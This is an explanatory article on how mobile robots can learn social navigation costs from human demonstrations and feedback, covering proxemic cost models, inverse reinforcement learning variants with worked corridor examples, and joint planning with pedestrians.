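# Learning social cost functions for robots from human demonstrations and feedback

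## What is a social cost function, and why learn one?

A mobile robot that meets a person walking towards it in a corridor can keep going straight and leave the person to step aside, move over to the wall, slow down, or stop and wait. All of these can avoid a collision, but they affect the person differently. A social cost function assigns numbers to these differences so that the robot's planning software can weigh them against the extra time or distance a considerate path takes. Engineers have mostly written these functions by hand. The alternative is to infer them from recordings of people walking, from people steering robots, or from people's judgements of what a robot did.

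### How a planner scores a path

The survey *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes navigation as a search for the sequence of motion commands that minimises a cost function, given the surroundings, the start and the goal. The cost can include travel time, clearance from obstacles, stability on rough ground or social compliance. The search usually runs on two levels. A global planner finds a coarse route through the building, and a local planner repeatedly works out the next few metres as the robot drives. The local planner handles the meeting in the corridor. One common type, the dynamic window approach, samples combinations of speed and turning rate that the robot could adopt next, scores each one and carries out the one with the lowest cost.

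For robots among people, Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, split the cost in two:

total cost = c(τ) + λ · cₛ(τ, τ̃)

Here τ is a candidate trajectory (a path together with its timing), c is the robot's private cost, such as time to the goal, and cₛ is the social cost. The social cost also depends on τ̃, the predicted movements of the people nearby, and λ sets its weight. The planner handles collisions separately, discarding any trajectory predicted to hit a wall or a person, however low its total cost. The survey leaves cₛ abstract on purpose and notes that the same formula could describe anything from courteous to hostile behaviour, depending on how cₛ is defined.

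The simplest way to fill it in is a weighted sum:

C(x) = θ · f(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + …

Each f is a feature, a measurable property of the trajectory x, and each θ is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. As an invented example, suppose the robot can pass the person in two ways and the cost has two features. The first is travel time in seconds. The second is closeness, which is how many metres the narrowest gap falls short of 1.2 m.

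| | Travel time | Narrowest gap | Closeness | Cost if θ = (1, 5) | Cost if θ = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pass | 10 s | 0.4 m | 0.8 | 10 + 4.0 = 14.0 | 10 + 2.4 = 12.4 |
| Wide pass | 12 s | 0.9 m | 0.3 | 12 + 1.5 = 13.5 | 12 + 0.9 = 12.9 |

With a closeness weight of 5, the robot passes wide of the person, and with a weight of 3 it goes straight on. The wide pass takes two seconds longer and gives the person half a metre more space, so the choice flips at a weight of 4, where an extra metre of space counts as much as four seconds. Doubling both the closeness and time weights would double every cost but leave the choice the same.

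A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each situation. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) describes deep reinforcement learning as training a policy by trial and error to maximise the reward collected over time. A costmap is a map of the surroundings in which each cell carries a cost; the older occupancy grid, as Xiao and colleagues explain, only marks cells as occupied or free. Costmaps suit social costs that depend on place, since the software can raise the cost of the cells around a person. They are less well suited to features such as how fast the robot passed someone or who went through the door first, because these are properties of the trajectory and not of any cell.

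### Costs written by hand

Most hand-written social costs derive from proxemics, the study of how people use the space around them, which the anthropologist Edward T. Hall founded in the 1960s. Hall divided the space around a person into four zones. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of navigation methods on a real robot, gives the outer limits as 0.45 m for intimate space, 1.2 m for personal space and 3.6 m for social space, with public space beyond. A planner can forbid the robot from crossing a boundary or add a penalty for crossing it.

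Hall's zones are circles, and people seem to mind intrusion from the front more than from behind. Later models therefore use an egg shape, usually an asymmetric Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill of cost with its peak at the person. For a point u metres ahead of the person and v metres to the side, the cost is

exp(−u²/2σ² − v²/2σₛ²)

where σₛ is the sideways spread, and σ takes one value in front of the person and a smaller one behind. With a front spread of 1 m and a rear spread of 0.5 m, a robot one metre ahead incurs a cost of 0.61, and a robot one metre behind only 0.14. *Socially Aware Motion Planning for Service Robots Using LiDAR and RGB-D Camera* (2024) is a typical use: a round hill for a person standing still, an egg for a person walking, both written into a costmap whose height and spread the engineer adjusts.

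The social force model began with a different question, how pedestrians move. *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995) proposed that a pedestrian accelerates as if acted on by the sum of several forces. One returns the walker to a preferred speed and direction within about half a second. Others push the walker away from people and walls, and some pull the walker towards friends or a shop window. The repulsion between people comes from a potential of 2.1 · exp(−b/0.3), where b is a distance in metres, measured using an ellipse stretched along the other person's direction of travel to leave room for their next step. The potential falls to 37% of its value with each 0.3 m increase in b. Forces from anything outside the walker's 200-degree field of view count half as much. In simulation, walkers following these rules formed lanes by direction, and two crowds at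 a narrow door took turns going through, although the model does not plan either behaviour.

These forces represent a walker's motivation, and the model does not imply that a robot should minimise them. Trepella and colleagues still turned them into a cost by summing their magnitudes along a candidate trajectory. They compared this "social work" with a Gaussian costmap and plain obstacle avoidance in 320 runs over eight scenarios, with 30 volunteers who walked around the robot and rated it.

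The hand-written costs helped somewhat. The dynamic window planner with the Gaussian costmap was the only configuration that reached its goal in every run, but the volunteers rated it about the same as the version with no social cost. In the scenario with a narrow turn, the same planner with the social force cost kept the largest distance of all eight configurations (0.83 m on average at the closest point), but it failed in four runs out of five because it stopped in the corner just as the pedestrian appeared. Its overall rating was 2.38 out of 5. A different planner without any social cost came as close as 0.50 m and scored 3.85. With five runs per combination, most such differences are only tendencies. The only rating difference in the whole study that survived statistical correction was in this scenario and concerned how natural the movement looked. The planner that kept its distance and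 stopped scored 1.0, while the one that came closer and kept moving scored 3.9.

### A queue, a conversation and an emergency

Distance-based costs fail more clearly when the meaning of a situation depends on something besides distance. Suppose the first person in a pharmacy queue stands two metres from the counter. A robot that cuts in at the counter, 1.3 m in front of that person, stays outside everyone's personal zone, while a robot that joins the back of the queue, 0.8 m behind the last person, enters one. A cost based on Hall's zones would therefore favour cutting in. The social force model has the same problem because it has no term for the order in which people arrived. Mavrogiannis and colleagues mention airport gate queues as an example of context that most planners leave out.

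A robot that drives midway between two people talking 2.6 m apart stays 1.3 m from each and again enters neither person's personal zone, but the same survey recommends treating such groups as impassable. If the two were strangers waiting in the same positions, driving between them would be fine. *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments* (2023) adds another function for the space that a group shares, but this helps only if the robot can tell a group from two people who are just standing near each other.

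*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) describes the urgent case of a hospital robot carrying an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than arriving. The features can stay the same here, but the weights need to change. If each second counts three times as much in the corridor example, with the closeness weight still at 5, the direct pass has a cost of 34 and the wide pass 37.5, so the robot should go straight on. A robot delivering mail in the same corridor should still take the wide pass. Francis and colleagues treat context in general as something that reweights the robot's other objectives. In their milder examples, a robot may drive more slowly in a daycare centre than in an office of the same shape, and may come closer to people in a crowded space than in an empty one.

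An engineer can handle each of these cases with another rule, and many papers add such rules. *Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation* (2016) uses an egg-shaped cost for a walking person and a round one for a standing person, because the egg shape would let the robot pass too close behind someone standing. It has other shapes for someone seated and for someone about to take an object from the robot, who must let it come within arm's length, plus a rule for overtaking on the left. *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation* (2020) assigns different spreads to different daily activities. These rules can also conflict. *SAP-CoPE* (2025) points out that a field wide enough for comfort in an empty hall can make the robot brake for no reason or trap it in a dense crowd.

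### What learning changes

Learning replaces the engineer's guess at the weights with an estimate from data. Suppose that people steering the robot down the corridor keep choosing the wide pass, which takes two seconds longer but adds half a metre of clearance. If they care only about time and closeness, their closeness weight must be at least 4. Each recording of their steering is a demonstration, and inverse reinforcement learning is the family of methods that infer a cost that explains the demonstrations.

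A robot can also learn without a cost function, either by copying the demonstrated actions directly (behaviour cloning) or by training a policy in simulation. The argument for learning a cost is that an ordinary planner can use it to find a new path when the goal or floor plan changes, while still rejecting paths that end in a collision. Xiao and colleagues object that systems that map sensor readings straight to motion commands need a great deal of data, usually offer no safety guarantees, and make it hard to find out why a collision happened. Trepella and colleagues planned to include reinforcement learning policies in their comparison but left them out because most generalised badly to the real robot. One popular policy made 0.5 decisions per second on the robot's computer, compared with 20 for the other methods. These results are evidence against particular policies on modest hardware,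 but they don't settle the question for policies in general.

Learning the weights does not add missing features to the cost function. If the cost includes only time and closeness, the robot will not learn to queue, however many demonstrations it receives. The method also does not determine what the data should be treated as evidence of.

### What the cost should match, and for whom

A learned cost could match how people move, which is the natural target when the data are recordings of pedestrians. The resulting robot would pass, yield and overtake roughly as a person does, but people may not want that from a machine. Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, prefer the term "socially aware" to "social" navigation partly because it does not require a robot to move as humans do. How people move near a robot is also doubtful evidence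 of what they like, because they adapt to the machine. Francis and colleagues report robots that had operated without collisions around their developers and then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned to keep out of the way without noticing it.

Another target is how people rate the robot. Francis and colleagues write that some researchers regard ratings of behaviour in real settings as the gold standard. A rating is an explicit judgement, and it can reflect things that don't burden the person, such as whether the robot looked competent or finished its job. Ratings also depend on who gives them. At the symposium that led to Francis and colleagues' guidelines, participants reported that newcomers were less forgiving of a robot's errors than robot researchers were, and that researchers were less forgiving than the staff who handled robots every day.

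The remaining target is the comfort of bystanders, the people near the robot who neither own nor steer it. Francis and colleagues adopt a definition of comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress. Comfort is a state of the person, so it is not the same as a path or a questionnaire score. Someone may step aside smoothly and still resent it, and someone who never noticed the robot has no opinion to report. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot in city streets, found that for much of the time most passers-by did not notice the robot at all. A cost fitted to any one of these targets may do well on the others, but researchers have to measure whether it does.

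It also matters whose wishes count. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), writing about delivery robots, distinguish the primary users, who are often customers, from passers-by and people who happen to be there. The operator, the company or hospital that runs the robot, is a third party. A customer wants the meal hot, the operator wants many deliveries per robot and few complaints, and the bystander wants to get along the pavement. At the end of August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocking her way. According to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company apologised and blamed an error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station. As far as the company's account goes, no planner had weighed her run against the deliveries, but the inconvenience still fell on someone who had ordered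 nothing.

Much of this conflict is over the value of λ, the weight on the social cost in Mavrogiannis and colleagues' formula. If an operator's staff give the demonstrations while working to a delivery schedule, the learned λ will reflect that schedule. If bystanders supply the judgements, they lose nothing when a delivery is late, so they may ask for more room than a customer would grant them.

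## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a cost from demonstrations?

In the corridor example, people who kept steering the robot along the wide pass showed that their closeness weight was at least 4, but their recordings set no upper limit. Weights of 5 and 5,000 both fit every choice they made, yet with a weight of 5,000 a planner would make the robot wait an hour rather than pass someone at 40 cm. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs another principle to turn such inequalities into usable weights, and its variants differ widely in the principle they adopt.

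### A problem with too many answers

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from a Markov decision process, the standard description of a decision problem, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. In their version, the learner sees the behaviour but not the reward, and has to find a reward for which that behaviour is the best possible. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the test that a candidate reward must pass. In every state, the demonstrator's action must lead on average to states worth at least as much in the long run as those any other action leads to.

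A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because it makes every action equally good. Any positive multiple of a reward that passes also passes. Ng and Russell chose among these rewards by preferring the one that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives, which a linear program can find. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that having many possible rewards also complicates evaluation. Comparing the values of a learned reward with those of the true one reveals little, since a rescaled reward produces the same behaviour, while two rewards that differ in only a few states can produce quite different behaviour. They suggest measuring how much true reward the learned behaviour gives up, which researchers can do only in test problems where they know the true reward.

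Clearly separating the demonstrations from their alternatives also requires a consistent demonstrator. Someone who walks down the same corridor ten times will not take the same path every time, so no single cost makes all ten paths better than their alternatives by a clear margin.

### Matching averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to imitate a demonstrator without identifying the correct cost function. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the average cost of a policy is the same weighted sum of its average features. For example, if the features are travel time and closeness, a robot that matches the demonstrator's average for each has the same average cost, whatever the weights are. If the match is only approximate, with a distance of at most ε between the two sets of averages, the average costs also differ by at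 most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to a collection. It stops when the margin is negligible. An engineer can then pick a policy from the collection, or the robot can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities set so that its average feature values match the demonstrator's.

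Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a simulated motorway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Two of the styles produced collisions equally often. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right and swerved back to hit cars in the right lane. In the other, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all traffic. The algorithm gave collisions a clearly positive reward weight in the swerving style (0.108, the largest of those printed) and almost none in the middle-lane style (0.009, compared with 0.81 for being in the middle lane). Counting collisions could not have distinguished the two styles, but the algorithm could because it compares what the driver did with what else they could have done. Abbeel and Ng warn, however, that their guarantee covers the behaviour and not the weights.

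Matching feature averages also doesn't fully determine the robot's behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator always keeps a gap of 0.9 m. A robot that passes half the people at 0.3 m and the other half at 1.5 m has the same average gap, but the people it passes at 0.3 m would not consider it a good imitation. Adding a feature that penalises small gaps more steeply would distinguish this robot from the demonstrator, but many different mixtures of paths usually have the same averages for any short list of features.

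### The maximum entropy solution

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used a principle from statistics to choose among these mixtures. Of all the probability distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrated feature averages, they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. Any other such distribution would favour some paths over others without a basis in the features.

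Let p(x) be the probability of path x, f(x) its features, and f̄ the average features of the demonstrations. The entropy is −Σ p(x) log p(x). It is zero when one path is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The task is to maximise it subject to two conditions: the probabilities sum to 1, and the expected features Σ p(x) f(x) equal f̄. The usual technique attaches a multiplier to each condition, here α for the sum and one θᵢ for each feature, and maximises

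−Σ p(x) log p(x) − α(Σ p(x) − 1) − θ · (Σ p(x) f(x) − f̄)

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero gives

−log p(x) − 1 − α − θ · f(x) = 0

and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = exp(−θ · f(x)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(−θ · f(x)) over all paths.

The quantity θ · f(x) is the weighted-sum cost from the corridor example. We derived it without assuming that people minimise it, since each weight began as the multiplier that enforces one average. In the resulting model, people choose among paths with some randomness. Paths of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, describe these choices as nearly deterministic when the stakes are high and close to random when the options have similar value.

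The weights still need values. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that matching the averages amounts to the same thing as choosing the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The log-likelihood per demonstration is

L(θ) = −θ · f̄ − log Z(θ)

and its gradient is

∂L/∂θ = E[f] − f̄

where E[f] stands for the features that the model expects under the current weights. If the model expects more intrusion than the demonstrator showed, the gradient for intrusion is positive and its weight should go up. With a linear cost and predictable movement, L has no false peaks, so small steps uphill lead to the best fit. The whole procedure is:

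1. Compute the average features f̄ of the demonstrations.
2. Start with some weights, for instance all zero.
3. Compute the probability of every path under the current weights, and from these the expected features E[f].
4. Add to each weight a small multiple of its gap, E[f] − f̄.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the gaps are negligible, then give the weights to the planner.

### Three ways past a person

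Suppose someone steers a robot past an oncoming person ten times, choosing each time from three possible passes. The features are the pass's duration in seconds and its intrusion, a score from 0 for a pass outside the person's personal space to 1 for a pass that almost brushes them.

| Pass | Seconds | Intrusion | Times chosen | Fitted cost | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 2 | 24.2 | 20% |
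| B | 9 | 0.5 | 6 | 23.1 | 60% |
| C | 11 | 0 | 2 | 24.2 | 20% |

The demonstrations average 9.2 seconds and 0.5 intrusion. With both weights at zero, each pass has a probability of one third, and the expected averages are 9.33 seconds and 0.5 intrusion. The expected time is 0.13 seconds too long, so a step of size 1 raises the time weight to 0.13 and leaves the intrusion weight at zero. The quick pass A becomes more probable, which raises the expected intrusion to 0.56. This is too high, so the next step raises the intrusion weight. Both weights then rise slowly together, and the fit takes on the order of a thousand rounds at this step size. It is slow because less time nearly always means more intrusion across these passes, so raising both weights at once changes the predictions very little.

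This example is small enough to solve by hand, and the answer is the same. The demonstrator chose B three times as often as either A or C, so B's cost must be lower than each of theirs by log 3, or 1.10. Comparing B with A gives 0.5θ₂ − θ₁ = 1.10, and comparing B with C gives 2θ₁ − 0.5θ₂ = 1.10. The solution is θ ≈ (2.20, 6.59), so one unit of intrusion adds as much cost as three seconds.

In a new corridor, the robot can pass in 8 seconds with an intrusion of 1, or in 10 seconds with none. The learned costs are 24.2 and 22.0, and the difference of 2.2 makes the wide pass nine times as likely as the close one. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator would take the wide pass 90% of the time, although in the old corridor the demonstrator took the pass without intrusion only twice in ten. Avoiding all intrusion there took three seconds longer than the close pass, which gave the two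 passes equal learned costs. In the new corridor it takes only two seconds longer. A planner that simply minimises the learned cost would take the wide pass every time.

The overall size of the weights doesn't affect such a planner, but in the maximum entropy model it represents how consistently the person chooses. Doubling both weights would leave the three-second trade-off unchanged but raise the probability of B from 60% to 82%.

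With three passes and two averages, only one set of frequencies fits, so maximizing entropy makes no difference. If there is also a fourth pass, D, which takes 10 seconds with an intrusion of 0.25, more than one set fits. Choosing A, B, C and D 2, 6, 2 and 0 times in ten gives averages of 9.2 seconds and 0.5 intrusion, but so does choosing them 2, 4, 0 and 4 times. The maximum entropy solution lies in between, at about 20%, 49%, 9% and 21%. Its weights on time and intrusion are (2.57, 6.94), so one unit of intrusion counts as much as 2.7 seconds instead of 3. The demonstrations are the same, but the answer changes because the method assumes the person had a different list of paths to choose from.

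Ziebart and colleagues had to make the same kind of choice with real data. They recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. To save computation, they compared each trip only with a limited class of reasonably good routes. On 7,403 held-out trips, the learned cost predicted routes that shared 79% of their distance with the driver's actual route, against 72% for a model that always predicts the fastest route and 77% for another IRL model. Most of the gain therefore came from learning a cost, and the choice of IRL method added a point or two.

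### The sum over all paths

Step 3 is easy with three passes but becomes hard with real movement. A robot that chooses every half second between four directions and waiting has 5²⁰ possible paths over ten seconds, about 95 trillion. If positions and speeds vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral over many dimensions. The method must recompute Z, or the expected features that depend on it, every time the weights change.

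Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming, which saves computation because many paths share the same ending. The algorithm divides the floor into cells and works backwards from the goal. For each possible move from a cell, it multiplies the exponential of minus the move's cost by the total already computed for the next cell, then adds up the results to get the cell's own total. These totals give the probability of each move, and a forward pass from the start then gives the expected number of visits to each cell. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, the backward pass for ten seconds of movement takes about 40,000 additions.

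But each property added to the situation multiplies the number of cells. Including speed, with ten levels in each of two directions, turns the 400 cells into 40,000. Adding the position of one pedestrian on the same grid makes 16 million. Kretzschmar and colleagues rejected grids for this reason, since they wanted costs that depend on velocity and acceleration.

Kretzschmar and colleagues instead used sampling, which replaces the sum over all paths with an average over some of them. They modelled the movements of everyone in an encounter jointly, representing each person's trajectory as a smooth curve. The cost had five features for the movement itself: travel time, squared speed, squared acceleration, and two terms that rise steeply near other people and near walls. They drew samples with Hybrid Monte Carlo, an algorithm that follows the slope of the probability towards likely trajectories.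 The trajectories between passing someone on the left and passing on the right nearly hit that person, and they are so improbable that a sampler on one side almost never crosses to the other. The researchers therefore sampled each side separately and fitted another maximum entropy model to the choice of side, with features for passing on the left and for cutting through a group.

Importance sampling is a more general technique. It draws M paths from some convenient distribution q and estimates

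Z(θ) ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−C(xⱼ)) / q(xⱼ)

where C is the current cost and the division by q corrects for paths that the sampler draws too often. The estimate is poor if q seldom produces the low-cost paths that make up most of the sum, and nobody knows which paths those are before learning the cost. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, alternate between the two problems. They train a policy on the current cost, use its runs as samples to improve the cost, and go back to the policy. With small batches they also had to put the demonstrations themselves among the samples. Otherwise the fit could improve without end by lowering the cost of the demonstrated paths, because no sample would register the change in Z.

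Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to pedestrians filmed on a campus and a pavement. Their simulation removes one recorded pedestrian, puts the robot in that person's place and replays the rest. They reused runs stored while training the policy instead of driving new ones for every update of the cost. Training took 7.2 hours, compared with 28.4 for a method that makes new runs each time, and needed about a hundredth as many simulated steps. The robot intruded on people's space less often than the pedestrians it replaced. Baghi and Dudek suspect this is because many of those pedestrians were walking close to friends, while the robot was always alone. However, *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes Z as intractable in large domains, and earlier deep methods as needing many long demonstrations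 and many rounds of training.

Levine and Koltun avoid the search for other paths altogether. They assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would have improved it, and approximate the cost near it by a quadratic. The integral then has an exact solution, known as the Laplace approximation. If a path had a single adjustable number, and the cost had slope g and curvature h at the demonstrated value, the probability density of the demonstration would be roughly

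√(h/2π) · exp(−g²/2h)

The method looks for weights that give the cost function a slope near zero and high curvature at the demonstrated path, so that every small departure from the path would have a higher cost.

A demonstrator then does not have to find the best path overall. Levine and Koltun's example is a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a roundabout route. But the approximation also learns nothing from the other routes the demonstrator could have taken. Applied to pedestrians, it could learn how much room to leave when passing someone on the left, but not why the pedestrian chose the left or went around a queue instead of through it. *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) uses the approximation to learn human drivers' cost functions, where much of the behaviour of interest is small adjustments of speed and position.

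### Other members of the family

Maximum entropy IRL returns one set of weights, however little data it has. Bayesian IRL combines a prior belief with the likelihood of the demonstrations to produce a probability distribution over weights. In the three-pass example, weights half the fitted size make the ten observed choices 69% as probable as the best fit does, so ten choices are only weak evidence against them. With a hundred choices in the same proportions, the figure falls to about 2%. A robot that keeps track of this uncertainty could drive more cautiously or ask for another demonstration.

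The early Bayesian methods also used a different model of choice, in which the probability of each action depends on the cost of the best path that begins with it. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their own path-based model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. Its predictions therefore depend on where the paths branch, which has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. A Bayesian method can avoid this flaw by using the path-based model instead.

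Gaussian-process IRL drops the assumption that the cost is a weighted sum. Under that assumption, raising the intrusion from 0 to 0.5 in the three-pass example adds exactly as much cost as raising it from 0.5 to 1, though people may well mind the second increase more. A Gaussian process fits a flexible curve, assuming only that similar inputs have similar outputs, so the cost can rise slowly at first and then steeply. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the computation grows with the number of reference points needed to fit the curve, and that complicated costs need many.

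Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the linear cost function in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a neural network. Most of the procedure stays the same. The method compares the predicted number of visits to each state with the number the demonstrator made. The cost should rise where the prediction is too high, and backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, adjusts the network's parameters accordingly. A network with a single linear layer is equivalent to the original method. With convolutional layers, which process a map in overlapping patches, the network can learn useful features directly from a raw map. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial problems, but its use has since spread. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) uses such a network to learn how to dock a boat.

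This flexibility makes the learned cost harder to inspect. Nobody can read a trade-off such as "one unit of intrusion is worth three seconds" from a network with thousands of parameters, and a network can fit the demonstrations with costs that make little sense in other situations. Finn and colleagues, who also use networks, found they needed much stronger constraints on the cost than linear methods do.

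Adversarial methods replace the sum over paths with two networks trained against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the robot's, and the robot's policy earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derived this approach from IRL. They proved that learning a cost without any restriction on its form, and then training a policy on it, yields a policy that visits every state and takes every action as often as the demonstrator does. A policy can therefore be trained to match those frequencies directly, without first learning a cost. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) finds that most work that constructs a reward from demonstrations now uses adversarial methods.

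The missing cost matters for social navigation because a planner in another building would need it. Once the imitation is perfect, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the robot's paths from the demonstrated ones, so its output doesn't rank one path above another and can't serve as that cost. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) changed the method to produce a reward. They report that new policies trained on this reward worked even after considerable changes to the environment.

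### How this differs from copying

Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrated actions as correct and fits a function that predicts the action from the situation. It doesn't need a cost, a list of possible paths or Z. In the three-pass example it would learn to take B 60% of the time, which would not help in the new corridor, where there is no B. IRL can still work out an answer there because it learned what the demonstrator was trading off.

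Cloning also has trouble in familiar places. A small error takes the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, where it has fewer examples and makes a larger error. Ho and Ermon say these compounding errors are why cloning tends to need large amounts of data. Abbeel and Ng compared their IRL method with a simple copier in a 128-by-128 grid, where an expert collected rewards that lay in a few regions. The IRL method came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. The copier, which repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and otherwise moved at random, needed far more. The test suited IRL, though, because the features it received marked out exactly the regions that held the rewards.

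*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) makes a similar argument about the board game Go. If a program that copies a strong player ends up in a kind of losing position that the player never got into, it has no example to follow, but a program that has inferred that the player wants to win can practise from that position. The example somewhat overstates the advantage of IRL for social robots, because winning at Go is a much clearer goal than being considerate in a corridor.

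Copying can work better than IRL when the cost has the wrong features. Suppose the demonstrator always stops behind the last person in a queue. A cloned policy with a camera may learn to stop there too, at least in queues like those it has seen. IRL with only seconds and intrusion as features can fit the stop only by raising the intrusion weight, which penalizes coming close to people more heavily everywhere, including in corridors where nobody is queuing.

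## How is a cost learned when people and robot react to each other?

In the examples so far, only the robot or its demonstrator chose a path, and the oncoming person walked on regardless. In a real corridor, both adjust their paths, partly in response to each other. This affects how a robot should plan and what its designers can infer from a recording of people walking.

### A corridor that looks blocked

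Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robotic wheelchair in a corridor 2.4 m wide. They take up the middle 1.2 m, leaving 0.6 m on either side, but the wheelchair is 0.7 m wide. A planner that treats them as moving obstacles extends their paths in straight lines, finds no way past and stops. A person in the wheelchair's place would keep going, because people who see someone coming usually move over or fall into single file.

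Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) gives two reasons for it. The first is uncertainty about where people will go. A cautious planner rules out every place where each person might be in a few seconds, and in a crowd these places soon cover the whole floor. Better prediction would help with that. The second is that the planner may not account for people making room, in which case the wheelchair would stay stuck even with a perfect forecast of each person's path.

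*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) compared planners in 488 runs. One planner predicted everyone's movements jointly, on the assumption that people help to avoid collisions. At densities close to 0.8 people per square metre, it did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. A planner without this assumption behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the joint planner. A planner based on the dynamic window approach was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

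Learning runs into the same problem. Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, point out that IRL methods that divide the floor into cells usually take the other pedestrians' movements as given. Suppose a recorded walker heads straight for a couple, who part to let the walker through. To judge the walker's choice, the method has to compare it with alternatives, such as stopping to wait. If it replays the couple's recorded movements each time, the couple part even when the walker stops. The walker then seems to have used a gap that would have opened anyway, and the comparison doesn't show that walking towards the couple opened it. Baghi and Dudek's simulation has this limitation because it replays recorded pedestrians around the robot.

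### One plan for everyone

In *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation*, Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2012) learned a probability distribution over joint trajectories, each of which specifies how everyone in an encounter moves. Kretzschmar and colleagues developed this into the best-known method of its kind. The method adds up each feature over all the people and the robot, so the cost of a joint trajectory includes everyone's travel time and acceleration, among other features. As in other maximum entropy models, lower-cost trajectories are more likely.

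Suppose a robot and a person are about to collide and need to end up 1 m further apart sideways. For a swerve of a given duration, the squared acceleration grows with the square of the sideways distance. If the robot does all the swerving, the cost is 1² = 1 in some unit. If each moves half a metre, the total is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The lowest-cost joint plan therefore has both of them make room, so the model predicts that the person will cooperate without needing a rule about politeness.

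The sum also implies a value judgement that a second of time or a unit of effort counts the same whether it is the robot's or a person's. Kretzschmar and colleagues built this equality into the features, so learning from the recordings could not change it.

The method models the choice of passing side separately from the exact path. It sorts the possible joint trajectories into classes, one for each combination of sides, and assigns a probability P(ψ) to each class ψ and then a probability density to the trajectories within it:

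p(x) = P(ψ) · p_ψ(x)

The features for passing on the left and for cutting through a group let P(ψ) reflect local habits, such as keeping right. A third feature is the lowest cost of any trajectory in the class. Four people who all meet form six pairs, and each pair can pass on either side, which gives up to 64 combinations. To reduce computation, the method considers only the few shortest routes around the furniture and tries both sides only for pairs who would come close to each other.

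Within each class, the method estimates the average features by Hybrid Monte Carlo, also known as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The algorithm treats the current joint trajectory x as a ball on a landscape whose height is the cost. It gives the ball a random push u, lets it roll for a few steps and proposes its new position x* as the next sample, with u* as its new momentum. It accepts the proposal with probability

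min(1, exp(H(x, u) − H(x*, u*))), where H(x, u) = θ · f(x) + |u|²/2

H is the height plus the energy of motion. In a perfect simulation, H would stay constant and every proposal would be accepted, so the rejections only correct for the error from simulating the roll in finite steps. Purely random changes to several people's paths would nearly always make the paths jerky or dangerous, and the sampler would hardly move.

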